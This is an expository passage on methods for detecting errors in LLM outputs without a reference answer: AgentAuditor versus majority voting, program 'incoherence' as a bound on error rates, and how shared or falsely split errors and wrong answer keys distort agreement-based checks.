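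In one example where the majority answer was wrong, AgentAuditor rejected one branch because it mixed up quantities for pizzas of different sizes, and another because it counted a person who wasn't in the problem. Yang and colleagues trained the judging model on examples designed to stop it from choosing an answer just because most agents gave it.

AgentAuditor beat majority voting by about 3.2 points on average across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks. Stronger agents had less to gain. For agents based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the improvement on GSM8K was 0.4 to 0.7 points.

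When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, AgentAuditor found the right answer 65% of the time on GSM8K and 82% on AMC, a set of competition maths problems. A majority vote gets all of these cases wrong. But AgentAuditor also rejected 3% of correct majorities on GSM8K and 8% on AMC. At those rates, it does better than voting on GSM8K if there is at least one case where only a minority is right for every 24 where the majority is right. On AMC, it needs about one for every ten.

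The tree can hide disagreements, because merging steps requires testing whether they agree, and that test can be wrong. If the embeddings match a step that gives a dose of 500 mg with one that gives 5000 mg, the tree may not fork there, and then the judge never compares the two doses. The method also can't recover the correct answer if every agent follows the same wrong reasoning.

### Disagreement as evidence of error

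Comparing programs can reveal errors even without a vote. If a task permits only one result for each input and two programs give different results, at least one of them is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this into a measurement. They define incoherence, $I$, as the probability that two programs sampled for the same task give different results on a random input. If $E$ is the probability that one program gives a wrong result, the chance that at least one of the two is wrong can't exceed $2E$. Therefore

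$$I \le 2E$$

If pairs of programs disagree 10% of the time, the error rate must be at least 5%.

The test covered 16 models, with ten programs per task and 1,000 inputs. Incoherence revealed 69% of the tasks with errors on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval, without using a correct program for comparison. Ranking the models by incoherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their actual errors, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. With GPT-4o, the check revealed 33% to 40% of the tasks with errors when it used two programs per task, and about 82% when it used fifty.

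Comparing programs can't reveal a mistake that all of them make. On MBPP tasks where the comparison found no disagreement, 19% of results were still wrong, compared with 30% across all MBPP tasks. On HumanEval, the figures were 5% and 11%.

Incoherence can fall as more programs make the same mistake. If a share $e$ of the programs gives the same wrong result and the rest are right, two programs disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$. This is 50% when half the programs are wrong, 18% when nine-tenths are wrong, and zero when all of them are. Low incoherence can therefore mean that a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

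Valentin and colleagues say the method never gives a false alarm, but this relies on their assumption that every input has exactly one correct result. Two correct programs can disagree on invalid inputs or on tasks with several correct outputs. Even when a disagreement proves there is an error, it doesn't show which program is wrong.

### Errors that only look shared

A coarse agreement test can make different mistakes look like the same one. Suppose five programs decide whether to launch an interceptor, and the right decision is not to. Two programs get everything right. The other three decide to launch because one miscalculates a circle, another miscalculates an angle and the third miscalculates a distance. If the vote compares only the decisions, launching wins by three to two. If it compares all 241 outputs from each program, no two faulty programs match, so the two correct programs form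 the largest group and win. But if all three had made the same mistake about the circle, their outputs could match completely, and a stricter test wouldn't help.

Recording only whether each program passed or failed has the same effect. Nogueira and colleagues counted a test as passed only if more than half of the programs passed it, whatever the failing programs returned. If two of five programs are right and the other three each give a different wrong output, this rule counts a failure, although a plurality vote would pick the right output. Keeping the actual outputs lets researchers check how many of the wrong ones match.

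False splits can also make the agents look worse than they are. On difficult maths problems, *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* found that choosing answers by symbolic equivalence beat ordinary self-consistency by 4.67 points. The correct answers were already among the candidates, so at least some of the errors came from how the vote compared or selected answers.

When models agree on an answer marked wrong, the answer key is sometimes mistaken. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the errors of 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer that was marked wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or the question had more than one correct option. But the key was usually right on the 160 questions that all 37 models missed.

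When Nogueira and colleagues inspected faulty programs by hand, they found that programs with different patterns of failed tests often had the same underlying fault. Comparing only the test results would therefore make the programs look more independent than they were.
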